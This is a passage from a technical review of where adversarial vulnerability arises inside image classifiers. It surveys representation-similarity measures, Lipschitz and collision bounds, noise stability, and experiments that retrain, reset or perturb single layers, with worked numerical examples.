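Here n is the number of images, a is an image's centred activations, and the numerator uses the a of the image that moves. The participation ratio d estimates how many directions the activations effectively vary in. With 10,000 images, d = 100 and a moved image whose a has typical length, the limit is about 0.001. A CKA this low would suggest that the two representations are almost unrelated, although the other 9,999 images had not moved.

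Moving a whole group of images can have the same effect. If the group moves directly away from a boundary between classes, that boundary still separates them, but CKA falls. The movement also has no effect on later layers if their weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues also adjust networks so that CKA rises or falls sharply with little change in behaviour. It is therefore worth checking a sudden drop in a layer profile by removing the images that moved furthest and recomputing the curve.

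CKA can also miss changes that matter. Davari and colleagues cite experiments by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt in which deleting the directions where activations vary least hardly changed CKA but reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on those activations. An attack that changed activations along such directions could leave CKA high. Cianfarani and colleagues say this weakness doesn't affect their use of CKA, and they found similar patterns with two other measures. But they compared layers only on clean images in that check, so it doesn't cover the curves that compare clean images with attacked ones.

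Comparing two networks on clean images reveals even less about how they respond to perturbations. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two ordinary ResNet-18s from different starting weights and found a CKA of 0.967 between them. For each image, they then constructed a different input that one network represented almost identically, and used CKA to test whether the other network did too. The average score was only about 0.6. Two adversarially trained networks had a slightly lower ordinary CKA (0.937) but scored about 0.94 on the new test.

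### Whether robust networks converge

These doubts affect a 2022 claim by Jones and colleagues that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations, whatever their architecture. If this is true, findings about a layer in one robust network might transfer to others, which would make layer diagnosis much easier. Ghofrani and colleagues report the same convergence across their three kinds of training. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a variant of CKA that is more sensitive to small-scale structure, and also finds that similarity between architectures increases with the ε used in adversarial training.

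Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim with CKA and three other measures: one that rotates two sets of points into the best possible alignment, one that compares each image's ten nearest neighbours, and one that compares the shapes the points form. They applied all four to the layer just before the classifier. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant increase for ordinary images.

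Even on ImageNet, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the networks' representations were less similar for images they classified differently, but three of the four measures showed higher similarity for those images. They then replaced each robust network's final layer with a new linear one and trained it on the existing representations. Most of the new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original ones had, although they were less accurate on clean images and less robust.

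The disagreement therefore arose largely in the final layer, so comparing the preceding layer could not reveal it. Klabunde and colleagues recommend treating similarity scores as exploratory and confirming any conclusion with other experiments.

### Ordinary corruptions and the Perturbation Evaluation Framework

Noise, blur and fog are not designed to cause errors, so they may affect a network's layers differently from attacks. *HOLE* (2025) examines the last encoder layer of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images. In that layer, both Gaussian noise and noise that corrupts 10% of the pixels made images of the same class spread out and the classes harder to separate. Results for a single layer can't show where in the network these changes began.

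*The Shape of Noise*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, introduces the Perturbation Evaluation Framework (PEF), which breaks down a network's response to a disturbance by layer to show where the network amplifies or suppresses it. CIFAR-10-C, the standard corruption benchmark for small images, summarises a network's errors across many kinds of corruption as a mean corruption error. The paper reports that the patterns of amplification and suppression depend on the architecture.

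Some of its experiments inject perturbations directly into intermediate layers. An injected perturbation bypasses the earlier layers, so the change in the output depends only on the layers that follow. For example, network A from the first section has stretch factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 10, and network B has the same factors in reverse order.

| Where a perturbation of 0.1 enters | Output change in A | Output change in B |
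|---|---|---|
| At the input | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| After layer 1 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| After layer 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The outputs alone now distinguish the networks. Injection is also an intervention, so it directly measures an effect on the output that drift and CKA provide only indirect evidence of. Its results depend on the perturbation, though. A change of 0.1 may be large at one layer and negligible at another, and random noise injected at an inner layer may not resemble the change that fog in the image would cause there. An experimenter can reduce both problems by recording the drift that real corruptions cause at a layer and injecting perturbations of the same size and direction.

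*The Shape of Noise* also uses the profiles to choose which layers to stabilise. Lower corruption error afterwards would not by itself show that the profile had identified the right layers, because stabilising any layer might help. The fair comparison is with a network stabilised equally strongly at randomly chosen layers.

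## What theory can say about one layer's share of the vulnerability

Drift, CKA and injected noise show how a layer responds to the perturbations tested, while a mathematical bound covers every perturbation within the budget. For a single layer, Lipschitz bounds limit how much the layer can amplify a perturbation, and collision bounds limit the accuracy of any classifier that uses only the layer's output.

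### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, this is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. A ReLU can't increase the distance between two inputs, and neither can max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region. The Lipschitz constant L of a chain of layers is therefore at most the product of the layers' own constants:

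L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues computed an upper bound for each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks.

| Layer | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
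| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product is about 793,000, leaving out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have bounds of their own. A bound L of this kind guarantees that if the leading logit exceeds every other logit by m, no perturbation with an ℓ₂ length below m / (√2 · L) can change the prediction. But with m = 10 and L = 793,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step produces a perturbation of length about 0.004, over 400 times as long.

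Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't imply that they exist. Later estimates suggest that the AlexNet bound is very loose. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports an upper bound of 2,510 for AlexNet, but the largest stretch factor among its sampled inputs was only 0.0073. For GoogleNet, a deeper network, the bound was 9.67 × 10¹² and the largest sampled factor was 0.048. Sampling can only underestimate the true constant, and a dedicated attack would probably find larger factors, so the true constant for each network lies somewhere between the sampled factor and the bound. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network.

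### Why the product misleads

The product assumes that each layer receives the perturbation in exactly the direction it stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10:

diag(0.1, 10) · diag(10, 0.1) = diag(1, 1)

Each of the two layers has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 100. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

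The product bound is just as misleading about how much a repair helps. Reducing the first layer's factor from 10 to 5 halves the bound to 50, but the true constant of the two layers together is still 1, because they now multiply one input by 0.5 and the other by 1.

Looking at neighbouring layers together removes part of this error. An algorithm called AutoLip, which for simple fully connected networks gives the product of spectral norms, bounds AlexNet's constant at 36.2 million in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. SeqLip, which treats consecutive layers in pairs, gives an approximate bound of 5.45 million. (Both are far above the 2,510 reported elsewhere, perhaps partly because people have trained several versions of AlexNet.)

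A more basic reason not to rank layers by their spectral norms is that the norms can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. One could therefore divide all the weights and biases of AlexNet's fifth convolution by 10 and multiply the weights of the next layer, the first fully connected layer, by 10 without changing any prediction. The bound for the fifth convolution would fall from 11, the highest in the table, to 1.1, the lowest, and the bound for the first fully connected layer would rise from 3.12 to 31.2.

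The scale of the logits also distorts comparisons over the course of training. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles its Lipschitz constant, but an attacker still needs the same perturbation to change its answer. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) tracked the product of spectral norms while AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The product kept growing after the network's excess risk, which measures how much worse it does on new data, had levelled off. When the product was divided by the margin, the gap between the correct logit and its nearest rival, the resulting curve fell instead.

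### Bounds around a single image

A local Lipschitz constant applies only to inputs within a certain distance of a given input. It can be much smaller than the global constant because a ReLU that outputs zero for every input in that region passes on none of the perturbation.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, which multiply separate inputs by 10 and by 1 before a ReLU. On a clean image, the first neuron's value before the ReLU is −5, and the second's is well above zero. A perturbation of 0.3 at the layer's input can raise the first value only to −2, so that neuron stays off, and the largest possible stretch factor is 1. A perturbation of 1 can raise the first value to 5, for a stretch factor of 5. A perturbation of 10 can raise it to 95, for a factor of 9.5, just below the layer's spectral norm of 10.

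*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) found the same pattern in real networks, including AlexNet, where the local bounds grew with the size of the perturbation and approached the spectral norm when it was large. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, combined local bounds across whole networks and reported the largest guaranteed-safe perturbations then known for AlexNet and VGG-16. Local constants are therefore better for certification. When they are used to compare layers, however, the ranking can depend on the image and the perturbation budget, and rescaling neighbouring layers still changes it.

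### Collisions between images of different classes

A Lipschitz constant limits how far an attack can move the activations, but it doesn't show whether the classes remain separable. Collision bounds address separability directly. If an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same picture, no classifier can label both correctly under attack, because it must give that picture a single label. For two classes, a conflict graph records these collisions, with a point for each image and a line between any two images of different classes that an attacker can make identical.

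Suppose a test set has five cats and five dogs, and the attacker can produce these collisions:

- cat 1 with dog 1 or dog 2
- cat 2 with dog 2
- cat 3 with dog 3 or dog 4

A matching is a set of lines with no image in common. The largest one here has three lines, for example cat 1 with dog 1, cat 2 with dog 2, and cat 3 with dog 3. Every classifier must get at least one image wrong in each of these pairs. The pairs share no images, so it makes at least three errors, and its robust accuracy is at most 70%.

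A classifier can also achieve 70% by labeling a picture "dog" if an attacker could have made it from any of the five dogs, and "cat" otherwise. It gets all the dogs right, along with cats 4 and 5, which have no conflicts. A theorem by König and Egerváry guarantees that the two numbers always agree for two classes, because the size of the largest matching equals the smallest number of images we must give up to remove every conflict.

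Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this to general probability distributions with two equally likely classes. They pair examples from one class with examples from the other and find the smallest possible fraction of pairs that the attacker cannot make identical. This fraction equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack. In the example, the best pairing has two such pairs out of five, so the fraction is 0.4 and e is 0.3.

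With more than two classes, the lowest possible error depends on more than which pairs of images an attacker can make identical. For example, a classifier that outputs probabilities might face three images from three classes. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the classifier can give each image's true class a probability of at least one half under any attack. If the attacker can make all three identical, the probabilities given to the true classes can average at most one third. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) therefore adds links between three or more images to the graph and finds the lowest possible error with a linear program.

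### Collisions inside a network

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, applied the argument to a network's first k layers, which they treat as a fixed feature extractor. Two images now conflict if the attacker can perturb them so that layer k outputs the same activations for both, even if the perturbed images still look different. Later layers receive only those activations, so their outputs are also the same for both images.

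For each pair of images u and v, the researchers look for the smallest budget at which a collision becomes possible. On the raw input with an ℓ₂ budget, this is half the distance between the images, because the attacker can move both to the midpoint. This budget can be smaller if a layer merges distinct inputs.

A layer of two ReLUs gives a simple example. Let u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). They are about 12.04 apart, so a collision on the raw input needs a budget of about 6.02. A budget of 5 is enough for a collision after the ReLUs, because the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and the ReLUs map both to (4, 0).

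For a linear layer, the necessary budget is half the length of the part of v − u that affects the output. If the layer keeps only the first of two coordinates, and the images are at (0, 0) and (6, 8), the budget falls from 5 to 3. Multiplying the layer's weights by 1,000 would leave it at 3, so this measure doesn't have the scaling problem of the spectral norm.

Comparing the bounds at successive depths gives each layer a share of the vulnerability. Suppose the lowest possible error rate under attack is 5% on the raw images, 12% after the first layer and 13% after the second. Layer 1 adds 7 percentage points of unavoidable error and layer 2 adds 1 point, given the layers before it. The true bound cannot fall with depth, because images that collide at one layer also collide at every later layer. If a computed bound does fall, the search must have missed some collisions at the deeper layer.

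The result remains valid if the search misses some collisions, because every collision it finds is real and missing others can only make the estimate of the unavoidable error too low. Finding collisions after several ReLU layers is hard because the set of solutions consists of many separate regions, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The algorithm of Bhagoji and colleagues starts from the midpoint between the two images, finds the exact best collision within the current region, and moves to a neighbouring region if that could reduce the budget further. It may stop at a local optimum, but it found far more collisions than a modified version of PGD did.

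They tested fully connected networks with hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons on two-class versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. They measured unavoidable harm by the lowest possible cross-entropy loss. The method in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) can compute this loss from the conflict graph. If two images conflict only with each other, each has a minimum loss of about 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half for each class.

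The first linear layer raised the minimum loss in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It reduces 784 pixel values to 300 numbers, so it must discard some differences between images. The ReLU after it raised the minimum loss considerably further. The second linear layer added little, while the second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the ordinary network. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide did worse.

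Adversarially trained layers had fewer collisions than ordinary ones, although training with a larger budget sometimes produced less robust layers than training with a smaller one. The first linear layer differed between networks trained with TRADES and those trained with PGD, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU. Comparing only the first layers would therefore have exaggerated the importance of this difference.

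These results come from small networks that were trained with attack budgets of 1 to 3 and tested with budgets of 2 to 6, so much of the evidence concerns attacks stronger than those used in training. The method would need to be much faster for modern image classifiers, and it doesn't cover networks with attention.

A collision bound can show that early layers have made some errors unavoidable, but it can't show that the remaining layers avoid the other errors. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that the later layers are robust if the early part of the network meets a robustness condition, called semirobustness, and each later layer depends on that part strongly enough. Without the dependency condition, a later layer could amplify any remaining drift. Applying the theorem to a trained network therefore requires checking both conditions.

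### Injective layers and random projections

A layer is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Such a layer creates no new collisions, so it counts as perfectly robust under the collision argument, however badly it distorts the data. In principle, a later layer could reverse the distortion exactly.

This makes the measure very sensitive to details that hardly affect the network. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In the earlier example, it would map the perturbed images to (4, 0) and (4, −0.05). These points don't collide, so the necessary budget goes back up from 5 to 6.02. But a later layer would have to detect a difference of 0.05 to benefit.

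The argument often doesn't apply to convolutional layers because they output more numbers than they receive. In the common CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, an image has 3,072 values, the first convolution outputs 65,536 and the last block still outputs 8,192. Only the average pooling before the classifier reduces the number of values below that of the image, to 512. Having more outputs than inputs doesn't guarantee that a layer is injective, but it makes this much more likely. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the first linear convolution of their small convolutional network did not raise the minimum loss. If the later convolutions and ReLUs also keep all images distinct, then by this argument the pooling and the classifier account for all of the vulnerability.

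Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* that larger feature maps help a network resist perturbations when they come before average pooling, but not before max pooling. If the drift across a map of n values has length r, their average can change by at most r/√n, while their maximum can change by r. Quadrupling n therefore halves the limit for the average, provided that r doesn't grow. The collision argument alone would not reveal this benefit if both the smaller and the larger map kept all images distinct.

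Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, make the collision argument informative for wide layers by adding a random linear projection. They multiply the layer's activations by a random matrix to get fewer values, then look for collisions among those values. After the projection, an attacker can cancel differences that the layer has shrunk more easily than large ones.

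The diag(10, 0.1) layer from the cancellation example shows how this works. Suppose two images differ by 8 in one of their two coordinates, and for simplicity let the projection just add the layer's two outputs together. The smallest budget that produces a collision is then:

| Where the collision occurs | Images differ in coordinate 1 | Images differ in coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 4.00 | 4.00 |
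| After the layer | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Raw input, projected | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| After the layer, projected | 4.00 | 0.04 |

The layer's effect is visible only with the projection. The layer then helps if the classes differ in coordinate 1, which it stretches, and does great harm if they differ in coordinate 2, which it shrinks. The projected raw input is a useful baseline because the projection itself discards information.

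However, the new values are no longer limits on what the network can achieve, because they apply to a classifier that receives only the projected activations. The next layer of a real network receives all the activations, and training has adapted its weights to them. If the next layer is diag(0.1, 10), it restores the original input, and both projected values return to 2.83. A low projected value therefore shows that the layer has made the classes harder to separate with generic later layers, but the actual next layer may undo this. The values also depend on the random draw and the number of dimensions the projection keeps, so a comparison between layers should use the same number of dimensions and average over several draws.

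In *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks*, Gao et al. (2026) prove a related result, that a whole network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible value, where d is the number of input values. An earlier version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (2024), covers linear and nonlinear networks under various assumptions about their weights.

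The factor 1/√d appears in the simple case of a network that projects its input onto a single random direction. On average, only about 1/√d of the distance between two images lies along that direction, so an attacker can give them the same output with a perturbation smaller by about that factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation would be about 55 times smaller than the one needed to fool an ideal classifier.

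Gao et al. report that the theory matches experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet classifiers. The claim that compression is "the root cause" goes beyond this evidence, because adversarial training makes a network much more robust without changing any layer's width. The directions that the layers preserve must matter, as well as their number.

### Noise stability

In *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018), Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang injected Gaussian noise into individual layers of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the relative error at later layers. When the noise had a tenth of the norm of the layer's input, the error shrank rapidly as it passed through the network, although the worst-case bound, a product of spectral norms, would allow it to grow enormously.

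For a linear layer, the calculation is short. Let h be the layer's input, and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of its values. The typical relative error in the output is then

σ · ‖W‖_F / ‖Wh‖,

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The error is small when the layer stretches the actual input h much more than it stretches a typical random direction. Arora and colleagues call a version of this ratio the layer cushion, and measure it on the training data.

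A layer can suppress random noise and still pass on an attack in full. Suppose a layer multiplies one direction by 10 and 9,999 others by 0.1, and the clean input has length 1 and lies in the stretched direction. Random noise of length 0.1 causes a relative error of 0.1 before the layer and about 0.0014 after it, because almost all of the noise lies in the directions that the layer shrinks. An attacker's perturbation of the same length in the stretched direction causes a relative error of 0.1 both before and after the layer.

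Arora and colleagues use noise stability to prove that a network can be compressed to far fewer parameters with little effect on its outputs, and from this they derive a bound on the compressed network's error on new data. Their result does not cover attacks. They observed the stability in a conventionally trained network, and such networks usually have almost no robust accuracy.

### Bottleneck layers in random networks

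Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove that adversarial examples exist in untrained networks with random weights. Their networks have a fixed number of layers and a single output, whose sign is the prediction. If no layer is too narrow compared with the widest, some small step along the gradient very probably changes the sign for any given input x. The step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where the constant depends on the depth and the required probability.

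The proof shows that such a network is almost linear near x. The output of a random linear function w · x is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, because w and x are nearly at right angles. Moving x by about ‖x‖/√d against the direction of w is therefore enough to change the output's sign.

Bottleneck layers matter because the narrowest layer up to a given point limits how many independent directions the perturbation can still take there. In the proof, this width also limits the drift. Ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on depth, an input perturbation of size R produces a drift at layer i of at most

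(1 + √(dᵢ / d_min)) · R,

where dᵢ is the width of layer i and d_min is the smallest width before it, counting the input. For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons after a bottleneck of 100 has a factor of 11. The clean activations also grow with √dᵢ, so the limit on the relative error is roughly R/√d_min once the later layers are much wider than the bottleneck. Widening those layers further barely changes it.

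Adversarial examples can occur in random networks without bottlenecks, so these results do not show that bottlenecks cause them. An earlier proof by Daniely and Schacham required every layer to be much narrower than the one before, but the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues also applies when all the hidden layers have the same width. Unlike a collision bound, that theorem is about one random function of the input and does not limit the best classifier that could be built on a layer. A random output layer can be easy to fool even if a better one, using the same activations, would be robust.

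Depth also changes the result. If the number of layers grows fast enough with input size, a random network's output is almost constant, and small perturbations are unlikely to change its sign. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the proof's assumption of independent random weights no longer holds. The theorem therefore can't identify the vulnerable layer of a trained classifier, even one with an obvious bottleneck.

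## Retraining, resetting or perturbing the weights of single layers

A more direct way to find which layers make a trained network vulnerable is to change the weights of some layers, keep the rest fixed, and attack the whole network again. Any change in robust accuracy then comes from the changed weights.

### Retraining on one side of a cut-off

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided image classifiers into six modules at the points where a network reduces the resolution of its activations. In a ResNet, module 0 is the first convolution, modules 1 to 4 are groups of residual blocks, and module 5 is the final linear layer. They trained a network conventionally, picked a cut-off between two modules, and gave all the layers on one side new random weights. They then trained those layers on attacked images while keeping the other side frozen.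 They also did the reverse, retraining one side of an adversarially trained network on clean images.

The experiments used VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger images than CIFAR-10. The training attack was PGD with seven steps at ε = 8/255, and clean images made up half of each batch during adversarial retraining. The robust accuracy figures come from 200 steps of PGD from a single starting point.

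On CIFAR-10, networks were robust only if their early modules had been trained on attacked images. Retraining only the late modules on attacked images did not make a network robust. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness, with little effect on its clean accuracy.

Siddiqui and Breuel then moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain in robust accuracy, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. The first seven layers contain only about 3% of the weights in the standard architecture, so the late modules failed despite having far more weights to adjust.

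Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, had already found a similar pattern in a WideResNet with 45.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They divided the network into 17 blocks, reset the last block and retrained it on clean images, then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained only the last batch normalisation and the final linear layer, but dropped suddenly when they included more blocks.

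They also froze networks trained on other datasets and trained only a new final layer, using clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Source of the frozen layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, conventional training | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet, conventional training | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 88.33% | 22.66% |

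The attack budget was 8/255 in the first two rows and 5/255 in the last two. Frozen robust layers pass on some but not all of the robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained an entire network of the same type as in the last row on CIFAR-10, it scored 53.11%.

### Larger images and other combinations

The later modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet dataset, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50, modules 2, 3 and 4 also contributed substantially to robustness. Retraining everything except the first two modules still gave poor robustness, but retraining only the initial modules was not enough either. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" therefore doesn't hold for their largest dataset.

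They suggest that objects fill more of a larger image, so the network must combine information over a wider area. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 32 × 32 image to a single position by the end of module 4, but it reduces a 224 × 224 image only to a 7 × 7 grid. "Early" may therefore mean something different on each dataset. But the ImageNet experiment also used a one-step training attack, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and no clean images during adversarial retraining, so image size may not be the only cause of the shift.

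A single cut-off can't test combinations such as modules 1 and 4 without the modules between them. Siddiqui and Breuel therefore retrained every combination of modules in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and compared the median accuracy of combinations with and without each module. The median robust accuracy fell whenever the early layers lacked adversarial training. They conclude that no special combination of early and late modules is robust, but medians can't rule out such a combination. Each module is missing from 32 of the 64 combinations, and up to 15 of those 32 could be robust without affecting the median.

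### CURE and the frozen first block

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) later found a combination that did work, in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*. They started from a conventionally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and adversarially retrained nine combinations of its four blocks (modules 1 to 4 above). Retraining blocks 2 and 3, with block 1, block 4 and the final layer frozen, worked best and gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially training all layers. Retraining only block 1 lowered both. Fine-tuning the blocks without resetting them first produced the same pattern.

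These results seem to contradict those of Siddiqui and Breuel, because the best network kept a conventionally trained block 1. The number of weights in each block may explain part of the difference. In the common CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, they are:

| Block | Weights (millions) | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 8.39 | 75.1% |

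Block 1 may be too small to learn robust features by itself. The description of the experiment also doesn't mention the convolution before block 1. If that convolution stayed frozen, retraining block 1 left out the layer that gave Siddiqui and Breuel their largest gain.

The baseline also matters because full adversarial training often overfits, which lowers accuracy on attacked test images if training continues too long. Gowda and colleagues report that a similar network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.21% at its best to 42.46% at the end of training. The network with retrained blocks 2 and 3 was relatively stable. If they compared the networks at the end of training, part of the retrained network's advantage may come from overfitting less, and it would be fairer to compare each network at its best point.

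The two studies may be compatible, since Balogh and Jelasity's model-stitching experiments recovered some robustness when the join was very close to the input. Training blocks 2 and 3 may similarly recover some robustness when only block 1 is frozen, but would not if the frozen part were longer.

The training method that Gowda and colleagues built on this experiment, CURE, selects individual weights instead of blocks. It gives each weight w the score

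α · |∂L_clean/∂w| + (1 − α) · |∂L_attacked/∂w|,

where the two losses come from clean and attacked images and α sets the balance between them. In ResNet-18, CURE freezes the 30% of weights with the lowest scores. It also keeps a slowly updated average of the network's past weights, and trains the network to agree with it.

With both weight selection and the averaged copy, CURE reached 86.76% clean accuracy and 49.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.41% and 48.37% with neither. Weight selection alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, so CURE's overall score is weak evidence about which parts of a network need retraining.

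### Resetting layers without retraining them

Resetting a layer avoids the many epochs that retraining takes. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its random starting weights. They called the layer ambient if accuracy barely changed and critical otherwise. In a stricter test, they gave the layer new random weights instead.

In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the others were ambient, but replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. VGG networks also had critical early layers and ambient late ones. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread throughout the network.

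An ambient layer may still be useful if other layers can make up for its loss. In a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting any one residual block other than the first in each group raised the error rate from 8.54% to 8.74% on average, but resetting all of these blocks together gave poor results. Suppose two blocks each add 1 to the score of the correct class, and the network answers correctly if the total is at least 0.5. Resetting either block alone leaves the answer correct, so testing one layer at a time would show both as ambient, but resetting both causes an error.

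Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the resets on ResNet-50 and also measured accuracy under attack (robust accuracy). In conventionally trained networks, resetting early layers tended to increase robust accuracy, which they took as further evidence that the vulnerability lies in those layers. But a CIFAR-10 network that classifies every image as a cat has 10% robust accuracy, since no perturbation can change its output, while an undefended network that works normally has close to 0%. An increase of up to ten points may therefore occur simply because the reset broke the network.

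In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the first layers were especially sensitive to resets. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that adversarial training had changed those layers the most. However, in their digit network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relationship between how far a layer's weights had moved during training and how much resetting the layer harmed performance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried random resets as a defence. Each time their network classified an image, they replaced the weights of one randomly chosen residual block in each of its two stages with one of four stored sets of random weights. Clean accuracy fell from 91.05% to 87.70%, but accuracy rose from 12.75% to 71.18% under FGSM and from 0.33% to 9.65% under PGD. The attacks did not account for the randomness, so a perturbation calculated for one version of the network was often applied to another. An adaptive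 attack could average the gradient over many versions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks might break the defence completely.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, removed individual weights from an adversarially trained vision transformer by setting them to zero. They compared random weights with those that had received the largest gradients during adversarial training:

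| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 43.60% |
| Random 5% | 81.83% | 39.48% |
| 5% with the largest gradients | 29.82% | 3.70% |

The random comparison shows that the choice of weights matters as well as their number. But clean accuracy also collapsed, so these weights aren't specific to robustness. Wang and colleagues point out that robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion, but this could happen in any badly damaged network, because the images it still classifies correctly are probably close to the boundary between classes.

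### Adding noise to one layer's weights

Small random changes do less damage than resets. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) added noise to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 separately during single-step adversarial training and measured how the loss changed. The early layers were the most prone to distortion during catastrophic overfitting, when a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks but still withstands single-step ones. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the early layers also distorted sooner.

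Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026), in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*, ran a similar test on networks that classify molecules, represented as graphs. Each network had two graph convolutions and a linear classifier. For each layer, they added random noise with between 0.2% and 5% of the length of that layer's own weights, and averaged the absolute change in loss over 60 trained networks and eight noise samples for each:

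| Layer | Average over all noise levels | At 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.00058 | 0.00178 |
| Second convolution | 0.00016 | 0.00045 |
| Classifier | 0.00030 | 0.00093 |

A layer's position doesn't determine its sensitivity. Their theory includes a bound in which later layers can multiply a disturbance from an earlier one, and consistent with this, the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive. But the classifier, which has no layers after it, was about twice as sensitive as the second convolutional layer.

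Because the noise scales with each layer's weights, rescaling neighbouring layers doesn't affect this test as it does spectral norms. However, the noise is random, so the test says little about attacks. For a fully connected layer with n inputs h and weights W, weight noise with a fraction q of the weights' length causes a typical relative error in the output of

q · ‖W‖_F · ‖h‖ / (√n · ‖Wh‖).

Adding random noise of length q‖h‖ to the layer's input would cause the same typical error, so the test is close to the noise-stability measurement of Arora and colleagues and has the same limitation. Wan and colleagues, however, were studying a change in the type of molecule between training and testing, not attacks.

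### Late drift and early causes

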